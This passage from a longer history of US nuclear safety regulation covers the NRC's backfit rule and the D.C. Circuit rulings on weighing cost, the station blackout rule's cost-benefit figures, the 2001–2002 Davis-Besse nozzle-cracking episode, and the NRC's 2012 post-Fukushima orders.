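The unions also made the practical objection that once a company had spent heavily on a reactor, the AEC would find it hard to refuse the operating license. The Court answered that the company was building at its own risk and that the agency had no authority to consider the investment. *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a later case about backfits in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted this passage at length. The Court's answer settled the law but did not remove the pressure to grant licenses. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit conceded that the unions' fear might have "practical force in some instances", but it refused to presume that regulators would neglect their duty.

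In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), a case about the Maine Yankee plant, the D.C. Circuit had held that the Atomic Energy Act does not require absolute assurance of a plant's safety, which no technology could provide. In its 1987 decision, the court compared the standard with a Supreme Court ruling on workplace safety, in which the justices observed that driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe.

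The 1975 decision also made it harder to challenge a license. A plant that complied with the regulations was presumed safe, and opponents could overcome that presumption only by showing that something about that particular plant cast doubt on the rules. A weakness shared by every reactor was therefore harder to raise in a licensing hearing than one peculiar to a single plant. The NRC also did not have to speculate about problems beyond the reach of current technology or data. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* calls the combined effect of such rulings an "irrebuttable presumption" in the agency's favor. The NRC could still address shared weaknesses through a general rule, but the rule on failed scrams had taken 15 years.

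In 2009, opponents of renewing Oyster Creek's license argued that "reasonable assurance" required the plant's owner to show with 95 percent confidence that the corroded steel shell of the containment was thick enough. The NRC's commissioners held that reasonable assurance depends on technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, not on 95 percent confidence or any other fixed percentage. The NRC does accept 95 percent in some individual calculations, such as those for emergency cooling. But a plant's overall safety depends on many judgments that have no measured error, so a single percentage for all of them would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

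### The 1970 rule and its critics

A plant that was safe enough when the NRC licensed it may look less safe as engineers learn more. The AEC wrote its first backfit rule in 1970, explaining that rapid technical change kept producing new safety features. The rule let the agency order any change needed to bring a plant into compliance. It also let the agency order a change that would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety", but it set no test for "substantial".

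By the early 1980s, both sides were attacking the backfit rule. The Kemeny commission complained that the rule had not made the NRC look systematically at whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, an NRC task force on regulatory reform, led by James Tourtellotte, reported that the staff had ordered too many changes, and that these had cost consumers billions of dollars and might have made some plants less safe. The GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the NRC and the industry could not agree on what counted as a backfit. It wanted a designated NRC official to approve each backfit based on a documented analysis.

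These complaints could both be true, because without a required analysis the staff could order a useless change at one plant and overlook a necessary one at another.

### The 1985 rule

In September 1985 the NRC adopted a stricter rule that allowed it to require a backfit only if the change would substantially increase overall protection and the increase justified the direct and indirect costs. The staff had to analyze each proposal in writing, covering nine factors. These included the change in risk to the public, radiation doses to workers, the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, and the chance that a more complicated plant would be harder to run safely.

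The rule exempted changes needed to bring a plant into compliance or to ensure "no undue risk", another NRC term for adequate protection. But the agency wrote in its explanation of the rule that these exemptions did not cover "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk. The NRC would ignore cost when enforcing its existing safety standard but could consider cost when deciding whether to raise it.

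The Union of Concerned Scientists sued in November 1985, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act barred the NRC from considering cost in any backfit decision. It also objected that the NRC's analyses relied too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment and left out the money owners would save by avoiding an accident.

### The 1987 decision

On August 4, 1987, the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole rule but rejected the group's broadest claim. Judge Abner Mikva read the Act as giving the NRC two separate powers. Section 182 requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection, and the agency may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that level. Section 161 allows it to order further improvements that "minimize danger to life or property". The NRC does not have to use this second power, so it may weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to do so.

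Mikva relied partly on the wording of Section 182, which mentions only health and safety. Congress could have required cost-benefit analysis, as it had for flood control in 1936. He also cited the AEC's 1973 decision on Maine Yankee, which said that a plant "is no safer because it is needed" and rejected a proposal to balance a plant's risks against its benefits.

The court concluded from the NRC's explanation and its legal brief that the agency intended to consider cost when it redefined adequate protection. Mikva called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

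Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule needed clarification but thought the majority had gone too far. The NRC had not claimed a right to consider cost under section 182, so he saw no need to rule on the question. He also imagined an energy shortage in which an expensive safety measure would save a few lives but keep nuclear plants from operating. The resulting economic damage might kill more people than the measure saved, and a regulator forbidden to consider cost could not take those deaths into account. This was a real weakness in the majority's position, although Williams thought such a shortage unlikely, and Congress could change the law if one arose.

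He also explained why the NRC sometimes had to consider cost. Suppose a safety device adds $1 million to the price of a new reactor but costs $100 million to install in an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require the device everywhere or nowhere. Requiring it everywhere would force owners of old reactors to spend money out of proportion to the benefit, and might close some plants. If the NRC didn't require it at all, people living near new reactors would lose a cheap improvement.

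### The 1988 revision

The NRC did not appeal, saying that the decision matched its own policy. In 1988 it published a revised rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule kept the same cost-benefit test but clearly exempted three kinds of change: those necessary for compliance, those necessary for adequate protection, and those that involved "defining or redefining" what level of protection was adequate.

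The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the rule to include objective criteria for distinguishing adequate protection from anything beyond it. Utilities feared that the exceptions would apply so often that the rule would have little effect. The Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group, which represented them, wanted to delete the adequate protection exception because it considered the compliance exception sufficient. The NRC kept both because new information might show that a plant could comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

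The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), another D.C. Circuit panel led by Mikva upheld the revised rule without requiring objective criteria. The decision concerned only the rule's text, so opponents could still sue if the NRC misapplied the rule in a particular case.

### The two tiers as a decision procedure

Together, the Act and the 1988 rule created a mandatory tier, in which cost cannot excuse a plant from a necessary change, and a cost-benefit tier for further improvements. In deciding whether to order a change, the NRC has to answer up to four questions:

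1. **Does the plant need the change to comply** with the regulations, its license or its owner's written commitments? If so, the NRC can order it without a cost-benefit analysis.
2. **Does the plant need the change for adequate protection**, including any new level that the NRC now considers adequate? If so, the NRC must order it at any cost.
3. **If neither applies, would the change substantially increase overall protection?** If not, the NRC cannot order it, however cheap it is.
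4. **Would that increase justify the cost?** The NRC can order the change only if the answer is yes.

In the mandatory tier, cost can affect only the choice among methods that provide adequate protection. If a $5 million pump and a $20 million building would each do so, the owner can normally choose the pump. If the NRC has to prescribe a method itself, it can also consider cost, as long as the method achieves the required level of safety.

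The question about compliance settles many cases. Most of the backfits the NRC ordered at individual plants in the first year of the 1985 rule were for compliance, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register. The procedure also governs new regulations that apply to many plants at once, and the NRC soon used it for one such regulation.

### The station blackout rule

In June 1988, the same month it published the revised backfit rule, the NRC issued a rule on station blackout, 10 CFR 50.63. In a station blackout, a plant loses all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own emergency generators. Electric pumps stop, and the crew must rely on batteries and steam-driven pumps to cool the core until power returns. Rasmussen's team had identified station blackout as an important danger in 1975.

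The rule required each plant to show that it could cool its core and keep its containment intact for a specified time without alternating current. The time depended on how reliable the plant's generators and grid connections were. For many plants, it was four or eight hours.

The NRC justified the rule under the cost-benefit tier. It estimated that the rule would lower the average frequency of core damage by about 26 events per million reactor-years. At 100 reactors, the rule would avert a total radiation dose of about 145,000 person-rem and cost the owners about $60 million.

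The calculation shows how a small change in frequency can justify a large expense. If the 100 reactors had an average of 25 years left to run, they would operate for another 2,500 reactor-years. The expected number of accidents avoided would be

2,500 × 26/1,000,000 = 0.065

or about one chance in 15 of avoiding an accident. The estimate of 145,000 person-rem then implies an average of about 2.2 million person-rem for each accident avoided. At the $1,000 per person-rem that the NRC used at the time, the benefit was

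145,000 × $1,000 = $145 million

which is about 2.4 times the cost.

The NRC raised its value to $2,000 per person-rem in 1995 and later to a little over $5,000. At $5,000, the same dose would be worth $725 million. Even if inflation had tripled the owners' costs to $180 million, the benefit would be about four times as large. The old and new values are not fully comparable, because the old value of $1,000 also covered property damage outside the plant, which analysts later counted separately.

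The result is sensitive to the estimated risk. If analysts had overstated the reduction in accidents by a factor of three, a modest error by the standards of the Reactor Safety Study, the benefit in 1988 would have been $48 million, less than the cost.

The calculation also left out the money saved by not losing a reactor, an omission the Union of Concerned Scientists had complained about in its first lawsuit. If cleaning up a ruined plant and replacing its electricity cost $2 billion, a reduction of 0.065 accidents would save another $130 million, before discounting future savings. Adding this would nearly double the benefit. Without it, the analysis understates what society gains from the rule. The argument for leaving it out is that the owner already has a financial reason to protect the reactor, while the NRC's job is to protect the public.

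The NRC also made a judgment in choosing to use the cost-benefit tier. Station blackout had been on its list of "unresolved safety issues", which the NRC staff later described as issues that might involve adequate protection. If the agency had found the rule necessary for adequate protection, it could have required the same equipment without putting a dollar value on a person-rem.

### Whether to define adequate protection

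In 1988 the NRC gave its fullest argument for leaving "adequate protection" undefined. It said that a definition in words, such as "not zero risk" or "no undue risk", would not stop anyone from misusing the phrase. A numerical definition would be more useful, the agency said, but risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to decide licensing cases. It pointed out that some of the people now demanding numbers had previously criticized such estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists itself had written earlier that the decision ultimately depended on the "reasoned professional judgment of the responsible official."

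The NRC proposed to develop the standard through individual decisions, as common-law judges do, instead of defining it. It would explain each decision, and the decisions would build up into a body of precedent. The standard could then change as engineers discovered new hazards. A definition written in 1970, for example, would probably have centered on large pipe breaks. An undefined standard also allows the NRC to act on a danger that no risk assessment has included.

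The most serious objection is that the NRC can decide whether cost counts by choosing which tier a repair belongs in. Suppose a repair costs $50 million and averts 10,000 person-rem, worth $10 million at the 1988 rate of $1,000 per person-rem. The NRC must order the repair if the plant needs it for adequate protection, but cannot order it on those figures if the plant is already adequately safe. Because "adequate protection" has no definition, neither the owner nor the public can predict how the agency will decide.

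In August 1985, the commissioners declared that existing plants posed no undue risk. This in effect placed new severe-accident requirements for those plants in the tier where cost could be considered. The commissioners adopted the cost-benefit test the following month.

In the dispute over General Electric's Mark I containment, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the containment was too likely to fail if the core melted, and that concern about cost was blocking improvements. The NRC acknowledged substantial uncertainty about how the containment would behave in such an accident, but its staff judged that the overall risk from these plants was not undue, so they could consider cost when deciding whether to order changes. The NRC dismissed the group's view as unsupported assertion, but without a definition of undue risk, the group had no fixed standard for judging the evidence. After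 the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC placed some of its orders in the mandatory tier.

A ban on considering cost may also have the unintended effect of encouraging an agency to set the level of adequate protection low when it expects the necessary measures to be expensive, because it must order every measure needed to reach that level. A judge could object if the agency openly cited cost, but would find that motive hard to detect if the agency appealed to engineering judgment in general terms.

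The comments on the 1988 rule are some evidence that the NRC's past decisions had not made clear what "adequate protection" meant. The Union of Concerned Scientists claimed that the NRC had never ordered a backfit to achieve more than adequate protection. The utilities' group claimed that the NRC had never ordered one on the ground that compliance with its rules was not enough for adequate protection. Both organizations had followed the subject closely for years, yet they read the agency's past decisions very differently. The NRC replied that it had ordered backfits of the kind the utilities denied, and cited a 1986 staff paper.

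Under the staff manual that the D.C. Circuit struck down along with the 1985 rule, a plant's owner could appeal at every stage of an individual backfit, including the decision on whether the cost-benefit test applied, but the public had no opportunity to comment. The NRC revised the manual in 1988 but declined to put the new version through public rulemaking, saying that it concerned only internal procedure. Common-law precedent gets much of its authority from courts hearing both sides, but in backfit decisions only the owner had a regular way to argue that the agency had chosen the wrong tier.

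## Davis-Besse: a risk estimate used to delay a shutdown, 2001 to 2002

The backfit rule governed new requirements, but plant owners also asked the NRC to relax existing ones. A risk estimate could support such a request by showing that a test or inspection did little for safety. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more in all its regulatory work, as far as the state of the art allowed. According to the NRC's history of its severe accident decisions, PRA was meant to complement the deterministic approach. The staff would still check plants against fixed rules and safety margins, and treat a risk estimate as further evidence.

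### Regulatory Guide 1.174

In *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the NRC announced a guide to applying the policy when an owner wants to change a plant's licensing basis. Regulatory Guide 1.174 has five principles:

- The plant still meets the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It keeps enough defense in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
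- Any increase in risk is small.
- The owner monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle has numbers. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit of the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse, describes how the staff would normally treat an increase in core damage frequency (CDF):

| Increase in CDF, per million reactor-years | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Consider the change without further analysis |
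| 1 to 10 | Consider it, but require further analysis |
| More than 10 | Refuse |

Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years. A backup pump then fails once in 500 demands, and a second backup system fails once in 50. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

1/10 × 1/500 × 1/50 = 4 in a million per year

The owner wants to test the pump every six months instead of every three. A fault between tests would go unnoticed for about twice as long, which roughly doubles the pump's chance of failing and raises the frequency to 8 in a million. The increase of 4 in a million falls in the middle row. If the second system failed once in 10 demands, the increase would be 20 in a million, and the NRC would normally refuse the change.

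The guide did not explain how to weigh the principles against one another, or what to do if a plant failed some of them. In 2001 the NRC used it to decide whether to shut down a plant, a purpose it was not written for.

### Cracked nozzles and a draft order

In 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a smaller version of the accident that later happened at Three Mile Island. Its reactor vessel had a steel lid 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, lined on the inside with about three-sixteenths of an inch of stainless steel. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, most of them for the control rods.

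Engineers had known since the 1980s that the nickel alloy in such nozzles could crack. Most of the cracks ran lengthwise, and the NRC did not consider them urgent. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could cut all the way through a nozzle. The pressure in the vessel would then shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and coolant would escape through the hole.

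In August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. The inspection required a shutdown. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. The only other owner to ask for a date after December 31 proposed mid-January.

The staff had good reason to think that Davis-Besse was already leaking. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three of them had cracks running around the nozzle. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The plant's license allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles. In September the staff concluded that continued operation would satisfy only the first of the guide's five principles, and they later doubted that it would satisfy the first.

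On November 21 the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The NRC had issued only one such order to an operating plant, in 1987, after operators at Peach Bottom were found asleep on duty. About a week later the agency asked FirstEnergy whether it could propose anything that would make the order unnecessary. The NRC accepted the company's offer to shut down by February 16, lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598°F, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

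One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would barely slow the cracks in seven weeks. The staff expected the operator to help more, but later learned that he would also have other duties.

### How the NRC got its number

The two main parts of the calculation were how often a nozzle would break off and how likely the resulting leak was to damage the core. GAO hired three engineering professors to reconstruct the calculation.

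FirstEnergy started with 16 leaking nozzles at five similar reactors. It assumed that all the leaks had appeared in the previous two fuel cycles, or about 15 reactor-years, which gave 1.1 leaks per reactor-year. It then allowed for crack growth and assumed that its own inspections would miss only 5 percent of leaks. The company left out the four nozzles at the center of the lid because an analysis had found them not susceptible to cracks around the nozzle.

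The NRC's staff used the company's crack growth rates but gave it no credit for an earlier inspection, which raised the estimated frequency of a broken nozzle to about one in 30 per year. A staff member then lowered the estimate to one in 50, explaining later that the new figure was a best estimate instead of a more pessimistic one. The NRC also had an analysis from Argonne National Laboratory but did not use it because it was unfinished.

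| | FirstEnergy | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| A nozzle breaks off, per year | 1 in 390 | 1 in 50 |
| The leak then damages the core | 1 in 370 | 1 in 370 |
| Added core damage frequency, per year | 7 in a million | 54 in a million |
| Added chance of core damage in seven weeks | 0.9 in a million | 7 in a million, rounded to 5 |

Without the staff member's adjustment and the rounding, the NRC's last figure would have been 12 in a million. The consultants found no uncertainty analysis for any of these numbers. The NRC told them it believed its results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. The consultants thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of questionable value.

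Even if correct, the estimate did not support the delay. An increase in core damage frequency of 54 in a million per year was more than five times the level at which the NRC would normally refuse a change, and it roughly doubled the plant's existing frequency.

NRC officials replied that the risk would last only seven weeks. A plant is less likely to have an accident in seven weeks than in a year, but the seven-week figure of 5 in a million cannot be compared with the guide's annual limits, because almost any risk would fall within an annual limit if it were brief enough. The consultants suspected that some of the staff had confused the two measures. The NRC's separate guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits suggested a maximum added probability of 0.5 in a million. The agency's own estimate was ten times that maximum, and even FirstEnergy's was nearly twice it.

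The officials involved disagreed about how much the risk estimate mattered. Some told GAO that they had relied on it, and one said he had ignored it. Another had favored the shutdown order because he thought the data on cracking were too poor to show that a broken nozzle was unlikely.

### The hole in the lid

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, 2002. In March, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the lid and found three cracked nozzles. All three were among the four that FirstEnergy had left out of its calculation, and one had a crack running around it as well as along it. Acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of the nozzles, through all six inches of steel, leaving only the thin lining to hold in the coolant. The lining had not been designed to withstand the pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack.

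Operators dissolve boric acid in the cooling water of such reactors to help control the chain reaction. The NRC's staff thought that water leaking through a crack would turn to steam at once and leave dry crystals, which do little harm to steel. GAO's consultants explained that this was wrong because, as water evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated and more corrosive, and the liquid evaporates more slowly. A leak through a nozzle also had to travel along a narrow gap six to eight inches long, which gave the acid more opportunity to concentrate next to the steel.

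The NRC's risk model included only cracks that could sever a nozzle. The consultants believed that most of the damaging leakage came from cracks running along the nozzle, which the model left out. The estimate therefore did not include the possibility that a small leak could lead to a hole in the vessel.

The mechanism was already known, however. Two plants had found serious corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. An industry study that year concluded that concentrated boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year, and in 1988 the NRC asked owners to set up programs to control it. In a 1994 internal memo, NRC staff recognized that a cracked nozzle could leak acid onto the lid, but concluded from some analyses that the damage would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. The Electric Power Research Institute published further corrosion tests in 1998. An NRC official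 later said that the agency had not considered those data in its discussions with Davis-Besse because the institute had not formally submitted them. The institute said this was because the NRC charged a fee for submissions.

There were also signs at the plant. FirstEnergy's workers had to clean boric acid from the air coolers in the containment 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Rust particles collected in the air filters. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have thought them important at the time. Company records stated that workers had cleaned the lid during the 2000 outage, but the workers had left some of the deposits.

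Total unexplained leakage was between 0.15 and 0.25 gallon a minute, well within the limit of one gallon. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked 0.025 gallon a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

### How close the plant came

Engineers disagreed about how much longer the lining would have held. Early calculations at Oak Ridge suggested it could withstand twice the normal pressure and would have lasted at least another year. Researchers there then cut a similar cavity in a spare lid and tested it twice. It burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch in one test and at 2,000 in the other, which was below Davis-Besse's operating pressure of 2,185. In May 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed, though the rate of corrosion and the effect of the cracks were still uncertain.

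A burst lining would have caused a loss of coolant, but not necessarily a meltdown, because emergency pumps could still have cooled the core. Davis-Besse also had design problems in some of its high-pressure pumps and in the sump that collects spilled water for reuse. In its precursor analysis, the NRC estimated that these problems and the damaged lid together created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before the discovery. This was six times the threshold Oak Ridge had used for a significant precursor. It was about 110 times the annual estimate used in the 2001 decision, though the comparison is inexact because the earlier estimate did not include the pump and sump problems.

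### The Inspector General and GAO

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the staff seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, instead of asking whether they still had reasonable assurance of safety. The director of reactor regulation told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue the order, because he lacked a legal basis for it. The Inspector General found no sign that other staff shared this concern.

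Chairman Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for the commissioners, who unanimously rejected four of the five findings. He wrote that the staff had considered safety first and had agreed unanimously that seven more weeks of operation posed no significant safety concern. He added that the inspection had found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge a decision about cracks on the basis of corrosion that nobody had known about. The commissioners accepted only part of the fifth finding, agreeing that the staff should have recorded its reasons earlier and made sure it understood the company's proposed measures.

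The cracks support the staff's judgment on the narrow question of whether a nozzle would break off. Meserve's answer on cost is harder to assess. The staff could properly consider the expense of an early shutdown only if the plant was adequately safe. GAO found no records that could settle the matter, because the NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision and did not send FirstEnergy a written explanation until a year later. In it, the NRC said Davis-Besse did not have to show strict compliance with a regulation requiring that the vessel and its connected piping have an extremely low probability of failing.

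Meserve denied that the staff had demanded absolute proof, and the draft order supports him, since the staff had based it on a potentially hazardous condition, not a confirmed leak. But NRC officials took a position that nearly reversed the standard of reasonable assurance. They told GAO that they could not enforce the ban on leakage without more direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant down.

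GAO did not necessarily disagree with the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time, but concluded that the process "lacked credibility". It recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant. The NRC (2004) refused, saying its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations.

### Misuse and omission

The evidence that the NRC misused its guidance is strong. The staff's estimate exceeded the limits, and the staff did not analyze its uncertainty or show how the plant had come to satisfy the principles it had failed in September. But following the guidance would have shut the plant down only seven weeks earlier. The NRC's inspection team concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, so the failure to recognize it prolonged the danger much more than the misuse of the estimate did.

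The Lewis committee had warned in 1978 about what analysts might leave out of a PRA. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had already described the missing mechanism in its letters to plant owners, but the analysts did not connect it with the cracks they were studying. Even if they had, they could not have calculated the risk precisely. Estimates of how fast the cavity grew ranged from four to seven inches a year, and a study for FirstEnergy estimated that the lining could withstand more than 5,000 pounds per square inch, over twice the pressure at which one of the test lids burst.

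The guide's other principles were a partial safeguard against such omissions. An inspector can enforce a ban on leakage without knowing what a leak will do to the steel. The staff had also concluded in September that they could not be sure of the plant's defense in depth or safety margins, because nobody had inspected every nozzle. Those were sound reasons for an early inspection whether or not anyone had thought of corrosion. The older deterministic rules also had weaknesses. The leakage limit was far too high to reveal this leak, and the inspection rules let owners leave insulation over the nozzles.

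Davis-Besse also exposed a problem with using risk to decide what to inspect. If regulators inspect mainly what they already consider risky, they are less likely to find evidence that they have ranked something too low. In 2000 the NRC adopted a new oversight process that concentrated on the equipment it considered most important to safety. It dropped its procedure for inspecting boric acid programs, a procedure inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority. Under the new process, inspectors stopped reporting issues that seemed minor. The plant received the best possible rating, green, in every category until workers found the hole.

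There is still a good case that risk-informed regulation made plants safer. PRAs had already drawn attention to neglected dangers, such as station blackout, and to weaknesses specific to individual plants. According to Behr (2021), in *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate*, Wellock concluded that PRA could make accident risk knowable and improve defense in depth. He also quoted an NRC official who called each risk assessment a "statement of optimism" that engineers understand the dangers well enough.

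The performance data are encouraging but do not show how much of the improvement came from risk-informed oversight. The large fall in automatic scrams, for example, came before the NRC introduced its new oversight process. The agency said it could adopt a risk-informed approach because more than 25 years of operating experience had already made plants safer. Better maintenance, training and equipment probably account for much of that progress, and PRA helped direct some of that work.

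Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004. Repairs and replacement electricity had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for an ordinary refueling outage. The NRC now required much more thorough inspections of reactor lids. Its task force on the incident had recommended evaluating how well PRA methods handled equipment with no moving parts, such as reactor vessels. By May 2004 the NRC had postponed that work indefinitely because it lacked the resources.

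## Fukushima: what changed when the accident happened elsewhere, 2011 to 2019

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan, near the six boiling-water reactors of the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant. The three reactors that were running shut down normally, and when the grid failed, emergency diesel generators started at all six. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 meters high flooded the site. It was about 8 meters higher than the plant was designed to withstand. Five of the six units lost all alternating-current power, and Units 1 and 2 soon lost battery power as well.

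The operators worked in near darkness with few instruments. They lost the ability to cool Unit 1 within hours, Unit 3 after about 36 hours and Unit 2 after about 70, and fuel melted in all three. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running, and its power saved Units 5 and 6.

The three damaged reactors had General Electric's small Mark I containment. Pressure inside rose well above the design limit, and operators had to vent the containment before low-pressure pumps could force water into the reactors. According to the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012), the vent valves needed electricity and compressed air, which the plant had lost, and high radiation kept workers away from them. The delay in venting led to extensive core damage. Hydrogen then leaked into the surrounding buildings and exploded.

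The NRC had licensed American plants on similar assumptions. Each plant had to withstand the largest flood its designers thought reasonable, usually calculated decades earlier. Under the station blackout rule, many plants had to cope without alternating current for only four or eight hours, so their owners were counting on getting power back by then. Emergency plans also tended to assume trouble at only one reactor. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had ordered owners to prepare for fires and explosions that destroyed large areas of a plant. But in its *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses with Regard to Requirements for Mitigation* (2012), the agency acknowledged that those plans dealt with a local event at a single unit. At Fukushima, one flood disabled the cooling of several neighboring reactors.

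### The Near-Term Task Force

Within two weeks of the accident, Chairman Gregory Jaczko asked for a review of the NRC's own rules. Six senior staff members under Charles Miller finished it on July 12. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that existing equipment could reduce the damage if one occurred. It therefore found that continued operation posed no "imminent risk".

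Miller and his colleagues were more critical of the rules. The AEC had built its regulations around design-basis accidents in the 1960s and 1970s. When the NRC learned of a more severe danger, such as a failed scram or a station blackout, it wrote a separate rule and left the list of design-basis accidents unchanged. The industry dealt with other dangers voluntarily. For example, owners had written guidelines for operators to follow after core damage, but the NRC did not require them and its inspectors gave them little attention. Miller's group called the result a "patchwork".

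The task force thought this history had also distorted the meaning of adequate protection. Regulators had often treated the design basis as the limit of what adequate protection required, so anything beyond it was an optional improvement that had to justify its cost. The task force proposed a new category of "extended design-basis" requirements, which would cover some severe accidents and count as part of adequate protection. The category would include the existing rules on failed scrams and station blackouts, along with some matters the NRC had left to the industry.

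They argued that every layer of defense in depth has to work. Regulators cannot be sure that they have identified the largest possible flood, so a plant also needs a way to cope with a flood that exceeds their estimate. If that second layer is essential to safety, the NRC should require it without a cost-benefit test. They found that the NRC's guidelines for such tests mentioned defense in depth only twice in 46 pages.

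The task force made 12 main recommendations. It wanted owners to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards, strengthen their plants where necessary, and confirm the hazards every ten years. Plants would have to cope with a station blackout for at least eight hours using equipment already in place, and for 72 hours with additional measures.

ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Is the NRC on target with its call to redefine nuclear safety?* (2011) pointed out that Miller and colleagues called for sweeping change in their report while admitting that information about the accident was often unavailable or unreliable. The objection has some force against detailed new equipment rules but less against the main recommendations, because nobody needed a full reconstruction of the accident to see that one flood could disable several reactors for days. Miller and colleagues were also wary of repeating the response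 to Three Mile Island, when the NRC imposed some changes without a structured review and later removed them because they did little for safety.

The NRC's Near-Term Task Force called an accident with core damage and an uncontrolled release "inherently unacceptable" even if it had no significant health consequences. But it proposed no change to the agency's approach to land contamination, which it found sound because preventing a release also prevents contamination. That is true, but it does not help a regulator decide how much to spend on prevention, and the safety goals still gave no figure for lost land.

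### Three orders and two legal grounds

On March 12, 2012, the NRC issued three orders. The table gives the reason for each.

| Order | What owners had to provide | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Portable equipment, all plants | Means of cooling the core, containment and fuel pool at every reactor on a site at once | Necessary for adequate protection |
| Hardened vents, plants with Mark I and Mark II containments | A strong vent that operators can open without normal power | Necessary for adequate protection |
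| Fuel pool instruments, all plants | Remote readings of the water level over a wide range | Substantial increase in protection, exempt from the backfit rule |

The first order requires three stages of response. Operators begin with the equipment installed in the plant, then bring in portable pumps and generators stored on the site, and finally rely on supplies from elsewhere for as long as necessary. The industry had proposed a version of this strategy, called FLEX. Its main advantage is that an owner does not have to predict exactly what will disable the installed equipment. But the portable pumps must survive the same event, and workers must connect them in time. Workers at Fukushima's Unit 1 would have had only a few hours to do so.

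Many Mark I plants already had hardened vents, which their owners had installed voluntarily after a 1989 NRC letter. The reliability of these vents varied widely. Mark II containments were only slightly larger, and the NRC had never asked their owners to install such vents.

The third order concerned the pools where plants store used fuel under water. At Fukushima, people feared that the Unit 4 pool had boiled dry, and helicopters dropped water on the site. Later analysis found that the water had never fallen below the top of the fuel. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) argued that a reliable gauge would have kept responders from diverting effort to the pool.

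Borchardt (2012) had sent the commissioners the staff's drafts in February in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned*. The staff wanted to base all three orders on the clause of the backfit rule that covers "defining or redefining" adequate protection. Commissioner William Ostendorff objected. He thought that the agency should raise the general standard through a rule, after hearing from the public and the ACRS, and that an order was suitable when an unexpected event showed that compliance with the existing rules was not enough. He therefore supported the first two orders as necessary to ensure the existing level of protection, and denied that the NRC was "raising the bar" (Ostendorff, 2012, *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025*).

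He did not think the pool instruments were necessary for adequate protection, because Fukushima had not shown that their absence caused any release. They could not be justified on cost-benefit grounds either, because the staff had not shown that they were worth their cost. He proposed exempting the order from the backfit rule, which the NRC had formally done only once before, for a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes. The Commission adopted his position on all three orders. ANS's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders* reported the change of wording, which meant that the first two orders did not have to pass any cost test.

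The exemption was probably harmless in this case, since the instruments were useful and the agency lacked time for a full analysis. But the agency had shown that it could set the backfit rule aside for a change it considered important enough.

### Safe to operate, but not without changes

The first two orders seem contradictory. The NRC found that continued operation posed no imminent threat, but also that the new equipment was necessary for adequate protection. It gave owners until the end of 2016, at the latest, to install the equipment.

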